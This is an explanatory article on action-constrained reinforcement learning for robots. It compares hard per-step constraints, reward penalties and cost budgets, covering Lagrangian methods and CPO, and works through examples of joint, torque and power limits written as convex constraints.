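# Action constraints in reinforcement learning: limits that must hold at every training step

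## What an action constraint is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward later. In action-constrained reinforcement learning, every action the program carries out, both during and after training, must belong to a known set of permitted actions. This set may change from one moment to the next.

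Most of the limits come from machines. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) lists torque and power limits for robots, obstacle avoidance for factory arms, collision avoidance for autonomous vehicles, and energy efficiency in buildings. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) adds a non-mechanical example, in which a program that allocates a communications network's resources cannot allocate more capacity than the network has.

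In a simple example, a round robot stands on a flat floor with its centre at (0,0), with distances in metres. The robot is controlled by setting its velocity, whose components along the floor's two axes must each lie between −1 and 1 m/s. A round obstacle has its centre at (2,0). Their radii add up to 1 m, so they touch when their centres are 1 m apart.

### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. For the robot, the state is its position relative to the obstacle, and the action is a velocity with two components. The environment then returns a new state and a reward $r$, which is a single number. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the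 current state and action.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching a goal sooner, and also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end.

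A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. A deterministic policy, written $\mu(s)$, returns one action for each state, while a stochastic policy, $\pi(a|s)$, returns a probability distribution from which the agent draws its action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights, written $\theta$.

The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Unlike the immediate reward, it accounts for what happens later. For example, speeding towards the obstacle may earn the agent some reward now but lead to a large penalty two steps later.

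Work on safety often uses terms from control engineering to describe the same loop. As Murphy notes, control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, write the state as $x$ and the action as $u$, and minimise costs rather than maximise rewards.

### The actor and the critic

If the robot had only a few possible actions, it could compute $Q$ for each and take the best. But velocities and torques vary continuously, and dividing them into discrete settings quickly produces a large number of actions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint, the coarsest useful choice, already give $3^7 = 2187$ actions. Searching continuous actions for the one with the highest $Q$ at every time step was too slow to be practical with a large neural network.

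Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), avoids the search by training two networks side by side. The actor is the policy and chooses actions. The critic estimates $Q$. The agent stores each experience, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, in a memory called the replay buffer, and both networks train on random samples from it. For each sample the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \mu(s'))$, the reward that actually came plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. The actor's weights then move in the direction

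$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s_i)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s_i),$$

an average over $N$ sampled states of a product of two factors. The first is the change in the critic's estimate when the action shifts a little, and the second is the change in the action when the weights shift a little. Any correction between the actor's output and the motors can add a further factor to this product. For that reason the method of enforcing a constraint can affect what the policy learns as well as what the robot does.

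Four algorithms account for most of the work on action constraints, and they differ in how they update the policy:

- DDPG shifts the actor's weights so that the critic's estimate for the actor's own action rises, and its refinement TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) does the same with critics that learn from the smaller of two estimates, which curbs overestimation.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) shifts a stochastic policy towards actions with a high $Q$ while rewarding it for staying random, which keeps the agent exploring.
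- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes an action more probable if it did better than the policy's average in that state and less probable if it did worse, with a cap on how far one update can move the policy.

### The constrained problem

The constraint adds one object to the Markov decision process: for each state $s$, a feasible set $A(s)$ containing the actions allowed there. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, state the problem in the form now usual. The agent looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that solve

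$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad a_t \in A(s_t) \text{ at every step } t.$$

A neural network does not inherently keep its outputs inside $A(s)$, so we distinguish the proposed action, which the policy outputs, from the executed action, which the robot or simulator receives after any correction. The constraint applies to the executed action. A policy may therefore propose an infeasible velocity at every step and still satisfy the definition, as long as the proposal is always corrected before execution. The most common correction is projection, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest feasible one.

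The formula does not specify when the condition starts to apply, but Lin and colleagues explicitly require a training algorithm to improve the policy while keeping violations at zero at every training step. This is a strong demand because the policy takes most of its actions during training. In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, each run lasted 300,000 steps on a reaching task and a million on each of three walking and hopping tasks. Lin and colleagues also point out that a policy is most likely to propose actions far outside the feasible set early in training. A method that respects torque limits only after training cannot prevent a motor from burning out before then. Exceptions to this usage are rare, though Kasaura and colleagues mention one earlier method that does not enforce its constraints during training. A reward penalty, which subtracts an amount from the reward when an action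 breaks a limit, does not meet the definition on its own because the action still reaches the motors.

### Box constraints and the tanh output

The simplest feasible set is a box, with a separate lower and upper bound on each component of the action. The robot's velocity limits form one. Boxes are nearly universal in simulated control tasks, and the standard algorithms already deal with them by passing each output of the policy network through the hyperbolic tangent,

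$$\tanh(x) = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{e^x + e^{-x}},$$

which squeezes any real number into the interval from −1 to 1. An input of 0 gives 0, an input of 1 gives about 0.76, and an input of 3 gives about 0.995. Multiplying by the largest permitted value turns the result into a torque or a velocity in the right units. This is squashing, and for the robot it needs no scaling at all: whatever two numbers the network produces, the velocity after squashing respects the limits.

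Whether the executed action also stays in the box depends on whether the randomness comes before or after the tanh. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actor's action, and *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) describes the usual order, in which the noise is added after the tanh. An actor output of 0.95 plus noise of 0.2 makes 1.15, which breaks the limit, so the implementation has to clip the sum back to 1. SAC draws a random value from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and then squashes it, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, so the exploring action is already inside the box.

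Squashing a random value also changes its probability, which SAC needs in order to measure how random the policy is. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) gives the correction. If $u$ is the value before squashing, with $D$ components and density $\mu(u|s)$ (here the symbol stands for the Gaussian, and no longer for DDPG's actor), then the action $a = \tanh(u)$ has

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \log \mu(u|s) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log\left(1 - \tanh^2(u_i)\right).$$

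The correction is a sum because each component of the action depends only on its own input. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls the squashed Gaussian the most commonly used action distribution in continuous control, and the simplicity of this correction must be part of the reason.

Squashing fails on other constraints because it bounds each component independently. Kasaura and colleagues give the example of an upper bound on a weighted sum of the components. Suppose two motors accept commands $a_1$ and $a_2$ between −1 and 1 but share a supply that requires $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. The command (0.9, 0.9) satisfies both individual limits but exceeds the shared limit by 0.8. No tanh on $a_1$ can prevent this, because whether $a_1 = 0.9$ is acceptable depends on $a_2$.

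Shrinking the box restores safety, but even the largest box that fits under the shared limit excludes more than a third of the permitted commands. That box runs from −1 to 0.5 in each component, so its area is 2.25, while the feasible set has an area of 3.5. The excluded commands include (1, 0), which runs one motor at full power and leaves the other idle.

*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) offers a partial solution. It follows the tanh with an invertible matrix and a shift, which turns the box into a parallelepiped (a stretched and slanted box). In two dimensions this is a parallelogram, which can enforce some limits on sums exactly. For example, the diamond that keeps both $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$ between −1 and 1 is a parallelogram. But the two motors' feasible set is a square with one corner cut off, which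 has five sides, so no parallelogram can match it.

### Polytopes, convex sets and quadratic programs

The square with a missing corner belongs to the family of sets that most methods can handle. A linear constraint says that some weighted sum of the action's components may not exceed a given number. Stacking several of them gives the compact form $Ax \le b$, where $x$ is the action (and not, as in control engineering, the state), each row of the matrix $A$ holds one set of weights, and the matching entry of $b$ holds the limit. Actions that satisfy every row form a polytope, a region with flat sides, provided that the rows close it off in every direction. For the robot, with velocity components $v_x$ and $v_y$, the rows are

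$$v_x \le 1,\quad -v_x \le 1,\quad v_y \le 1,\quad -v_y \le 1.$$

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Convex sets include every polytope, but also shapes with curved edges, such as discs and ellipses, which a finite list of linear constraints can't describe exactly. A ring is not convex, because the line between opposite points crosses the hole.

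Convexity matters mainly because a closed convex set has exactly one feasible action nearest to any proposed action. A ring is not convex, and a proposal at its centre is equally far from every point of the inner edge, so there is no single nearest correction. If the set is a polytope, finding the nearest point is a quadratic program, which means minimising a quadratic expression (here the squared distance) subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems reliably, but solving one at every step takes time.

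Most of the literature therefore assumes that $A(s)$ is known in advance and that its constraints are linear or convex. Lin and colleagues assume that the set is convex and compact, where compact means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. A set that is known in advance can still change from step to step. In *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026), each joint of a robot may change its position command by at most a fixed amount per step, so the feasible set is a box centred on the previous command, and the box moves as the robot moves. The rule that defines the set stays the same, but the state has to include the previous command to apply it.

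Neither half of the assumption always holds. Many decisions in operations research, such as those about stock and scheduling, come in whole units. A warehouse can order two pallets or three but not two and a half, so its feasible set has gaps and is not convex. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) defines the feasible set for such problems as all actions that satisfy given inequalities and equations in $s$ and $a$, and notes that standard policies suit only fixed lists of actions or box-shaped sets.

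For the set $A(s)$ to be known, someone has to write it down. *ActSafeGuard* (2026), a recent method for large robot-control models, acknowledges that people still specify its constraints by hand, from knowledge of the task or from statistics of demonstrations. A guarantee that every action lies in $A(s)$ is only as reliable as the description of $A(s)$, and it does not cover hazards that the description omits.

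The robot's box of permitted velocities does not account for the obstacle. It permits the velocity (1, 0), full speed to the right, both at the starting point, where the gap to the obstacle is 1 m, and at the point (1, 0), where the two bodies already touch. The designer knows that the robot's centre must stay at least 1 m from (2, 0), which is a limit on positions. The positions that satisfy it do not form a convex set, because the straight line from (0, 0) to (4, 0) runs through the obstacle. But the robot commands velocities, so $A(s)$ has to be a set of velocities. Designers usually convert the position limit into a velocity limit with a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe and whose permitted rate of decrease limits the next action.

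## Choosing between a hard constraint and a reward penalty

Turning the obstacle into a limit on velocity takes work. A designer could instead subtract points from the robot's reward each time it hits the obstacle, and let it learn to avoid collisions. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning takes a middle course and caps how often, on average, the agent may break the limit. A penalty, a cap on average violations and a limit on every action can all express the same instruction to stay out of an area, but they permit different behaviour during and after training.

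### A shortcut through a forbidden zone

Suppose an agent can reach its goal through a forbidden zone or by a detour. Ignoring discounting, the route through the zone earns 3 more units of reward.

With a reward penalty, the designer replaces the reward $r$ with $r - wc$, where the cost $c$ is 1 when the agent enters the zone and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. If $w = 2$, crossing still comes out 1 ahead, so an agent that has learned the task perfectly crosses in every episode. If $w = 4$, crossing comes out 1 behind and the agent takes the detour. But suppose the sensor that triggers the penalty misses half of all crossings. The expected penalty drops from 4 to 2, and crossing is optimal again. In general, the penalty deters the agent only if

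$$w > \frac{g}{p},$$

where $g$ is the extra reward for crossing and $p$ is the probability that a crossing incurs the penalty. With a sensor that detects one crossing in ten, the weight has to exceed 30. Delay weakens a penalty too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 4 that arrives 29 steps after the extra reward counts for only 2.99.

The budget version is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent collects costs alongside its rewards, and the problem, as Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, and many others state it, is

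$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{with}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the budget. With a budget of 0.1 crossings per episode, the best policy crosses at random in one episode out of ten and earns 0.3 more on average than one that always takes the detour. Over 10,000 episodes it crosses about 1,000 times while meeting its constraint exactly. The budget does not settle how the violations are spread, either. An agent that enters the zone ten times in one episode out of a hundred also averages 0.1.

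A hard constraint removes from $A(s)$ every action that would take the agent into the zone. If the description of the zone is right, the agent never enters the zone and gives up the extra 3 every time.

| How the designer states the limit | Crossings during training | Best policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | No limit | Always crosses |
| Penalty of 4, incurred on every crossing | No limit | Never crosses |
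| Penalty of 4, incurred on half of crossings | No limit | Always crosses |
| Budget of 0.1 crossings per episode | No limit until the policy has adapted | Crosses in one episode out of ten |
| Limit on every action | None | Never crosses |

With a budget of zero, the best policy is the same as under the hard limit, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore allows no violations. Training still differs, because the agent has to incur costs to find that policy.

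### Learning from a penalty

An agent learns about a penalty by receiving it. The critic moves its estimates towards rewards the agent has received, so until a crossing has been penalised, nothing in the replay buffer distinguishes the zone from open floor. The first penalty comes, on average, at the second crossing if half of crossings are penalised, but at the hundredth if only one in a hundred is. Even then, a neural network usually needs many examples before its output changes much. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. In *CBF-RL*, they write that when collisions are rare, the policy seldom encounters the consequences of unsafe actions, and training becomes slow and unstable.

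A common remedy is to penalise the agent for approaching the limit as well as for violating it, so that it receives a penalty before a violation occurs. This helps, but it requires the designer to measure how close the agent is to the limit, which is much of what a hard constraint would require.

The weight is hard to set because the condition $w > g/p$ depends on two numbers that the designer rarely knows. The value of $g$ is the most that the agent could gain by breaking the rule, and training is how the designer finds out which behaviours earn the most reward. Choosing a very large weight to be safe creates a different problem. If completing the detour is worth 4 more than standing still, and random exploration pushes the agent into the zone on 5% of detours, then a penalty of 100 reduces the average return from a detour by 5, and the agent does better by not moving.

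*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see first-person images. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, each with a cost budget. One baseline, a version of PPO that subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, ended training with its average cost within the budget in 11 of the 18 settings, but in three of those 11 it earned almost no reward. On the second level of a task called Remedy Rush, it scored 0.01, while the paper's new method scored 44.02 within the same budget. On the hardest level of Detonator's Dilemma, its average cost was 19.79 against a budget of 5, only slightly lower than plain PPO's 23.72.

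### Adjusting the weight automatically

Lagrangian methods replace the fixed weight with one that changes during training. They combine the return and the cost in a single expression,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ plays the part of the penalty weight. The policy's weights $\theta$ move to increase the expression and $\lambda$ moves to decrease it. In the version that Girstl and colleagues use, the multiplier changes at the end of each episode according to

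$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C_{\text{ep}} - d)\big),$$

where $C_{\text{ep}}$ is the cost of that episode and $\alpha$ is a step size. An episode over budget makes violations more expensive, and an episode under budget makes them cheaper.

In the shortcut example with $d = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that starts at 0, an agent that responds immediately to every change in $\lambda$ crosses whenever $\lambda$ is below 3. Each crossing raises $\lambda$ by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$, so the agent crosses in the first 34 episodes, which brings $\lambda$ to 3.06. Each detour lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01. After seven detours $\lambda$ falls below 3 and the agent crosses again, and from then on it makes one crossing and nine detours in every ten episodes. This rate matches the budget, and the total over 10,000 episodes is about 1,030 crossings. With a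 budget of zero, $\lambda$ would never fall, and the agent would stop crossing after about 30 crossings.

Girstl and colleagues cite a proof that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, so solving for the policy and the multiplier together gives the same optimal value as the original problem. They note that the method converges to the optimal policy with unlimited data.

In practice a policy takes many updates to respond to a change in the multiplier. The multiplier equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past excesses over the budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers call this rule a pure integral controller, and that it reacts slowly, overshoots and oscillates. In the example, if the agent needed another 50 episodes to change its route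 after $\lambda$ passed 3, it would cross 50 more times and $\lambda$ would climb to about 7.5. Bringing $\lambda$ back below 3 would then take more than 450 detours.

One way to damp the oscillations is to make the multiplier also depend on the current excess and how fast it is changing, which turns the multiplier into a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. This adds settings that, according to Zhang and colleagues, rarely carry over from one task to another. Computing the best multiplier exactly at each step does not solve the problem on its own. Yu and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the budget, and their method adds terms that smooth the jump.

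### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, tries to keep the policy within budget from one update to the next. It extends TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a predecessor of PPO that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and makes the budget a condition on the update. The reasoning rests on a bound that Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, adapts from the CPO paper. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\pi_{k+1}$ the next one, then

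$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma B}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

Here $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost that follows from an action compared with the old policy's average in that state, and the expectation is over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy takes. $B$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average extra cost in any state, and $\Delta$ is the largest change in action probabilities in any state. If the last two terms add up to no more than the margin by which the old policy is under budget, the new policy is also within budget.

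The guarantee applies only to very small policy updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 19,800. Even if the middle term is zero and both $B$ and the margin are 1, no action probability may change by more than about 0.005 percentage points in any state. Yan's algorithm limits only the average change across states, which does not control $\Delta$, so the paper presents the bound as conditional. The bound also assumes that the agent starts within budget, and it applies to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

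### Violations counted during training

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, gave researchers common simulated tasks for comparing such methods, with a cost measured separately from the reward. Yu and colleagues cite its accompanying report as the source for PPO-Lagrangian, which is still a standard baseline. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment, and counts CPO among the early approaches.

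Papers usually report the cost of the final policy. Counts from the training itself are less common, and they look considerably worse.

Girstl and colleagues trained an agent to walk through a small simulated maze for 500,000 steps. Each step inside a marked area incurred a cost of 1, and the budget was 5 per episode. They counted the training episodes in which the agent reached its goal, and how many of those stayed within the cost budget. The figures are averages over ten runs. TRPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a PID-controlled multiplier.

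| Maze | Algorithm | Episodes that reached the goal | Of these, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | CPO | 7,735 | 2,753 (36%) |
| One room | PPO-Lagrangian | 25,727 | 1,094 (4%) |
| One room | TRPO-PID | 6,868 | 6,035 (88%) |
| Two rooms | CPO | 43 | 4 |
| Two rooms | PPO-Lagrangian | 8,856 | 5 |
| Two rooms | TRPO-PID | 20 | fewer than 1 |

In the one-room maze, PPO-Lagrangian completed more than 24,000 episodes over budget in an average run. It was still over budget when training ended, with an average cost of 18.4. In the two-room maze, CPO and TRPO-PID instead almost stopped reaching the goal. The researchers tuned their own method for the maze but ran these three algorithms with default settings, so the table is poor evidence about which algorithm is best. It is better evidence that including a budget in the problem statement may do little to limit violations during training.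 The table also understates the violations, because it counts an episode with five steps in the marked area as safe and leaves out episodes that never reached the goal.

Yu and colleagues measured something similar on simulated walking robots with a speed limit and a cost budget of 25. In their main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian finished within budget, with average costs of 22.46 on the four-legged Ant and 13.49 on the two-legged Walker2d. But when they ran it again and logged all of training, 38.7% of updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d were over budget. Their smoother multiplier reduced those shares to 6.7% and 13.0%. Even an update within budget can include many speed violations, since the budget allows an average cost of up to 25.

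Zhang and colleagues report even higher rates. On two simulated car tasks, with four different base algorithms, the standard Lagrangian update exceeded the budget for 55% to 81% of training, and the PID version for 45% to 73%. Their own controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances in the cost, exceeded it for 29% to 71%. Better multiplier updates help, but all of these methods learn from violations, and none brings the violation rate close to zero.

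Trained policies do not always stay within budget either. Yan tested policies from four budget-based algorithms after 320,000 training steps, using four simulated tasks with three budgets each. The best algorithm met the budget in 10 of the 12 settings, and the others in nine, four and two. Each setting had only three training runs, so the exact ranking could easily change.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) directly compares hard and soft enforcement by applying both to the same one-step-ahead condition. The hard version overrides any action that fails the check, so it has no hard violations by construction. The soft version replaces the override with a Lagrangian penalty. On a simulated quadrotor, its best saved policy had a violation rate of up to 35.40%, and its final policy had a rate of 59.35%. The soft version also scored 21% to 52% lower on the paper's performance measure across three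 environments, which the paper attributes to the agent hedging against the penalty. The violation rates are for saved policies, so they do not show how often the soft version broke the condition during training.

### The case for penalties

A penalty requires far less knowledge than a hard constraint. The designer only has to detect a violation after it happens, whereas a hard constraint requires knowing beforehand which actions would cause one. For example, it may be easy to install a sensor that detects when a robot slips on a wet floor or crushes soft fruit, but there may be no formula that predicts these events from the current state.

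Violations are also harmless in a simulator. A simulated robot that hits a wall loses some computing time and starts again, so thousands of collisions may be acceptable if they lead to a good policy. The measured rates above all come from simulations. They matter to someone who wants to train on a physical machine or needs some assurance about the final policy.

Penalties also leave the agent free to explore. Yang and colleagues warn that a safety filter can rule out so much behaviour that a complex robot never discovers novel or efficient movements. If a hard constraint forbids a zone twice the size of the real hazard, the agent can never find out that half of the zone is safe. But a penalty or multiplier that is too strong also restricts exploration, and does so without preventing violations. In the two-room maze, Girstl and colleagues found agents stuck in corners because they had overcorrected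 for the cost areas.

A simple penalty can beat a more elaborate method when its weight happens to suit the task. On the first level of HASARD's Precipice Plunge, the penalty baseline earned a reward of 237.72 at an average cost of 0.69, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 147.24 at a cost of 44.96. Both were within the budget of 50. A Lagrangian method does little to push costs far below the budget, since its multiplier falls whenever the cost is under it.

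Some limits are preferences. If jerky movement wears out a gearbox slightly faster, a large enough gain in speed would justify it, and a penalty lets the agent make that trade. The agent is then right to exceed the limit when doing so earns 3 more in reward and incurs a penalty of 2.

### Deciding, and using both

The choice depends mostly on how much harm a single violation would do and where it would happen. If one violation during training could break the machine or injure somebody, the limit has to apply to every action, as Lin and colleagues require. Penalties and budgets can't guarantee that, because the agent has to violate the limit to learn it. If the harm builds up gradually and only the total matters, as with energy use or wear, a budget expresses the limit directly, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight. If the designer would accept a violation for a high enough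 reward, a penalty is the natural choice.

A designer who can't write down $A(s)$ in advance and can't tolerate violations can either confine the learning to a simulator or use a smaller set that is certainly safe, as with the shrunken box for the two motors. The smaller set excludes some good actions.

A single robot can need hard constraints, budgets and penalties. For the round robot, the velocity limits of 1 m/s should be hard constraints because they are exact and trivial to enforce. A budget suits a cap on average battery use per trip, and a penalty suits a preference for smooth turns. The obstacle is more difficult because the choice depends on where the robot trains. In simulation, a penalty for each collision may be enough to train a usable policy. On a real floor, the robot needs a limit on its velocity before it moves, because full speed to the right from (0,0) closes the 1 m gap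 in one second.

It also makes sense to combine a hard limit and a penalty on the same hazard. If a safety filter corrects every dangerous proposal, the robot may earn the same reward for proposing a collision as for proposing the corrected action. Training then doesn't discourage dangerous proposals, and the policy remains dependent on the filter. Subtracting reward for each correction, or for coming close to the limit, encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself and can also help it learn through a projection. Yang and colleagues train with both a filter and a safety reward for this purpose, aiming to remove the filter at deployment. The filter also makes the weight of the penalty less critical. As long as the filter works, a badly chosen weight can slow learning or make the robot too cautious, but it can't cause a collision during training.

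## Writing a robot's physical limits as linear and convex constraints

The policy commands the round robot's velocity, so the velocity limits are already inequalities on the action. For most robots, the data sheet lists limits on torque, speed and power, but the policy commands only one of these, or something else such as the next joint position. The designer must then write each limited quantity as a function of the action, using the current state for the other variables. If the function is a weighted sum of the action's components plus a constant, the limit is linear. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, the actions that satisfy an upper limit on it form a convex set.

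The table lists common limits. Here $x$ is the angle each joint turns during one time step of length $\Delta t$, $\theta$ stands for the joint angles, $a$ for the joint torques, and $w$ now stands for the joint speeds instead of a penalty weight.

| Limit | Action | Inequality | Feasible set | Depends on the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | Movement $x$ | $-\Delta t\,v_{\max} \le x_i \le \Delta t\,v_{\max}$ | Box | No |
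| Joint position | Movement $x$ | $\theta_{\min}-\theta_i \le x_i \le \theta_{\max}-\theta_i$ | Box | Yes |
| Acceleration and jerk | Next acceleration | A lower and an upper bound for each joint | Box | Yes |
| Torque | Torque $a$ | $-\tau_{\max} \le a_i \le \tau_{\max}$ | Box | Only if the limit varies with speed |
| Torque | Movement $x$ | $\tau_{\min} \le Mx + c \le \tau_{\max}$ | Polytope | Yes |
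| Net power | Torque $a$ | $\sum_i w_i a_i \le P$ | Polytope (with the torque box) | Yes |
| Driving power | Torque $a$ | $\sum_i \max(w_i a_i, 0) \le P$ | Polytope (with the torque box) | Yes |
| Effort or heating | Torque $a$ | $\sum_i k_i a_i^2 \le E$ | Ellipsoid | Only if the weights $k_i$ do |
| Flat wall | Movement $x$ | $n^\top J x \le d$ | Polytope (with the speed box) | Yes |

### Joint speed and position

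The two simplest rows limit a joint's position and speed. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) uses both to train a robot arm whose policy outputs the movement $x$. Suppose a joint is at 80° and cannot go past 90°. Its top speed is 180° per second and the time step is 0.1 s, so the speed limit allows 18° in either direction. The position limit allows only 10° forwards, so $x$ must lie between −18° and 10°. If the joint is at 85° one step later, the upper bound falls to 5°.

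Some mechanisms link the joints. The legged robot in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has legs built from a loop of five bars, and the sum of two of its joint angles must stay between two bounds. This puts a linear constraint on the sum of the two joints' movements. Like the limit from the two motors' shared supply, it cannot be written as separate bounds on each movement.

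### Acceleration and jerk

If the joint at 80° takes the full 10° step, it reaches its position limit at an average speed of 100° per second and would have to stop instantly. A real joint can't, so it has to start slowing down earlier. Kiemel and Kröger (2020) worked out how much earlier in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*. They also limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because high jerk shortens the life of the joints and causes vibrations.

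The policy chooses each joint's acceleration at the next decision step, and the acceleration changes linearly until then. With a jerk limit $j$ and a time $\Delta t$ between decisions, the next acceleration must therefore be within $j\Delta t$ of the current one. At 20 decisions per second and a jerk limit of 60 rad/s³, $j\Delta t$ is 3 rad/s². A joint accelerating at 2 rad/s² may next accelerate at anything from −1 to 5 rad/s², or from −1 to 4 rad/s² if its acceleration limit is 4 rad/s².

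The position limit needs a calculation that looks further ahead. The highest safe acceleration is the one after which the joint, braking as hard as its acceleration and jerk limits permit, comes to rest exactly at the position limit. Kiemel and Kröger solve the equations of motion for this value and adjust the braking profile so that its changes fall on decision steps. They do the same for the other limits and take the smallest result as the upper bound. A mirrored calculation gives the lower bound. The policy outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the executed acceleration is

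$$\ddot\theta_{\text{next}} = \ddot\theta_{\text{low}} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,\big(\ddot\theta_{\text{high}} - \ddot\theta_{\text{low}}\big).$$

In the example with bounds of −1 and 4, $m = 0$ gives 1.5 rad/s². Every network output is feasible, and the construction leaves at least one valid acceleration at each later step.

Kiemel and Kröger tested this method on a simulated seven-joint arm that was rewarded for moving its joints as fast as possible. They compared it with two penalties, one that set the reward to zero at a violation and one that reduced it gradually above half of the limit. At 240 decisions per second, 52.7% of 1,000 test trajectories broke a limit with the first penalty, 8.0% with the second, and none with the safe range. The arm also moved faster with the safe range, at an average normalised speed of 0.91, compared with 0.71 and 0.51 for the two penalties. The task suits the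 method because it rewards the arm for working right at its limits, which a gradual penalty discourages. *TrueÆdapt* (2020), an earlier method from the same group, kept over 100,000 simulated trajectories within velocity, acceleration and jerk limits, but did not handle position limits in this way.

### Torque

For a policy that outputs torques, a torque limit is a box. The bounds often depend on speed, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply and leaves less voltage for producing torque. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, included this effect when they trained a four-legged robot to sprint. Their model splits the motor voltage into two components and requires

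$$v_d^2 + v_q^2 \le \left(\frac{0.95\,V}{\sqrt 3}\right)^2,$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage. The component $v_q$ grows with both torque and speed, and $v_d$ with their product. With the robot's 60 V supply, the right-hand side is the square of 32.9 V. Once the joint speed is known, the inequality leaves an interval of torques, so $A(s)$ remains a box, but a different one at each speed.

Simpler motor models ignore $v_d$ and permit torques at high speed that the motor can't deliver. In the paper's comparison, the full model led to a top speed of 12.4 m/s, a simplified motor model to 11.7 m/s, and training without the speed-dependent limit to 11.0 m/s. The physical robot reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. If the limit in simulation is too loose, the policy may learn to use torque that the motors can't deliver, so a looser limit doesn't necessarily make the robot faster.

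If the policy commands movements instead, the torque follows from the equations of motion. Pham and colleagues approximate the acceleration from the change in speed between steps, which gives

$$\tau = H(\theta)\left(\frac{x}{\Delta t^2} - \frac{\dot\theta}{\Delta t}\right) + C(\theta,\dot\theta).$$

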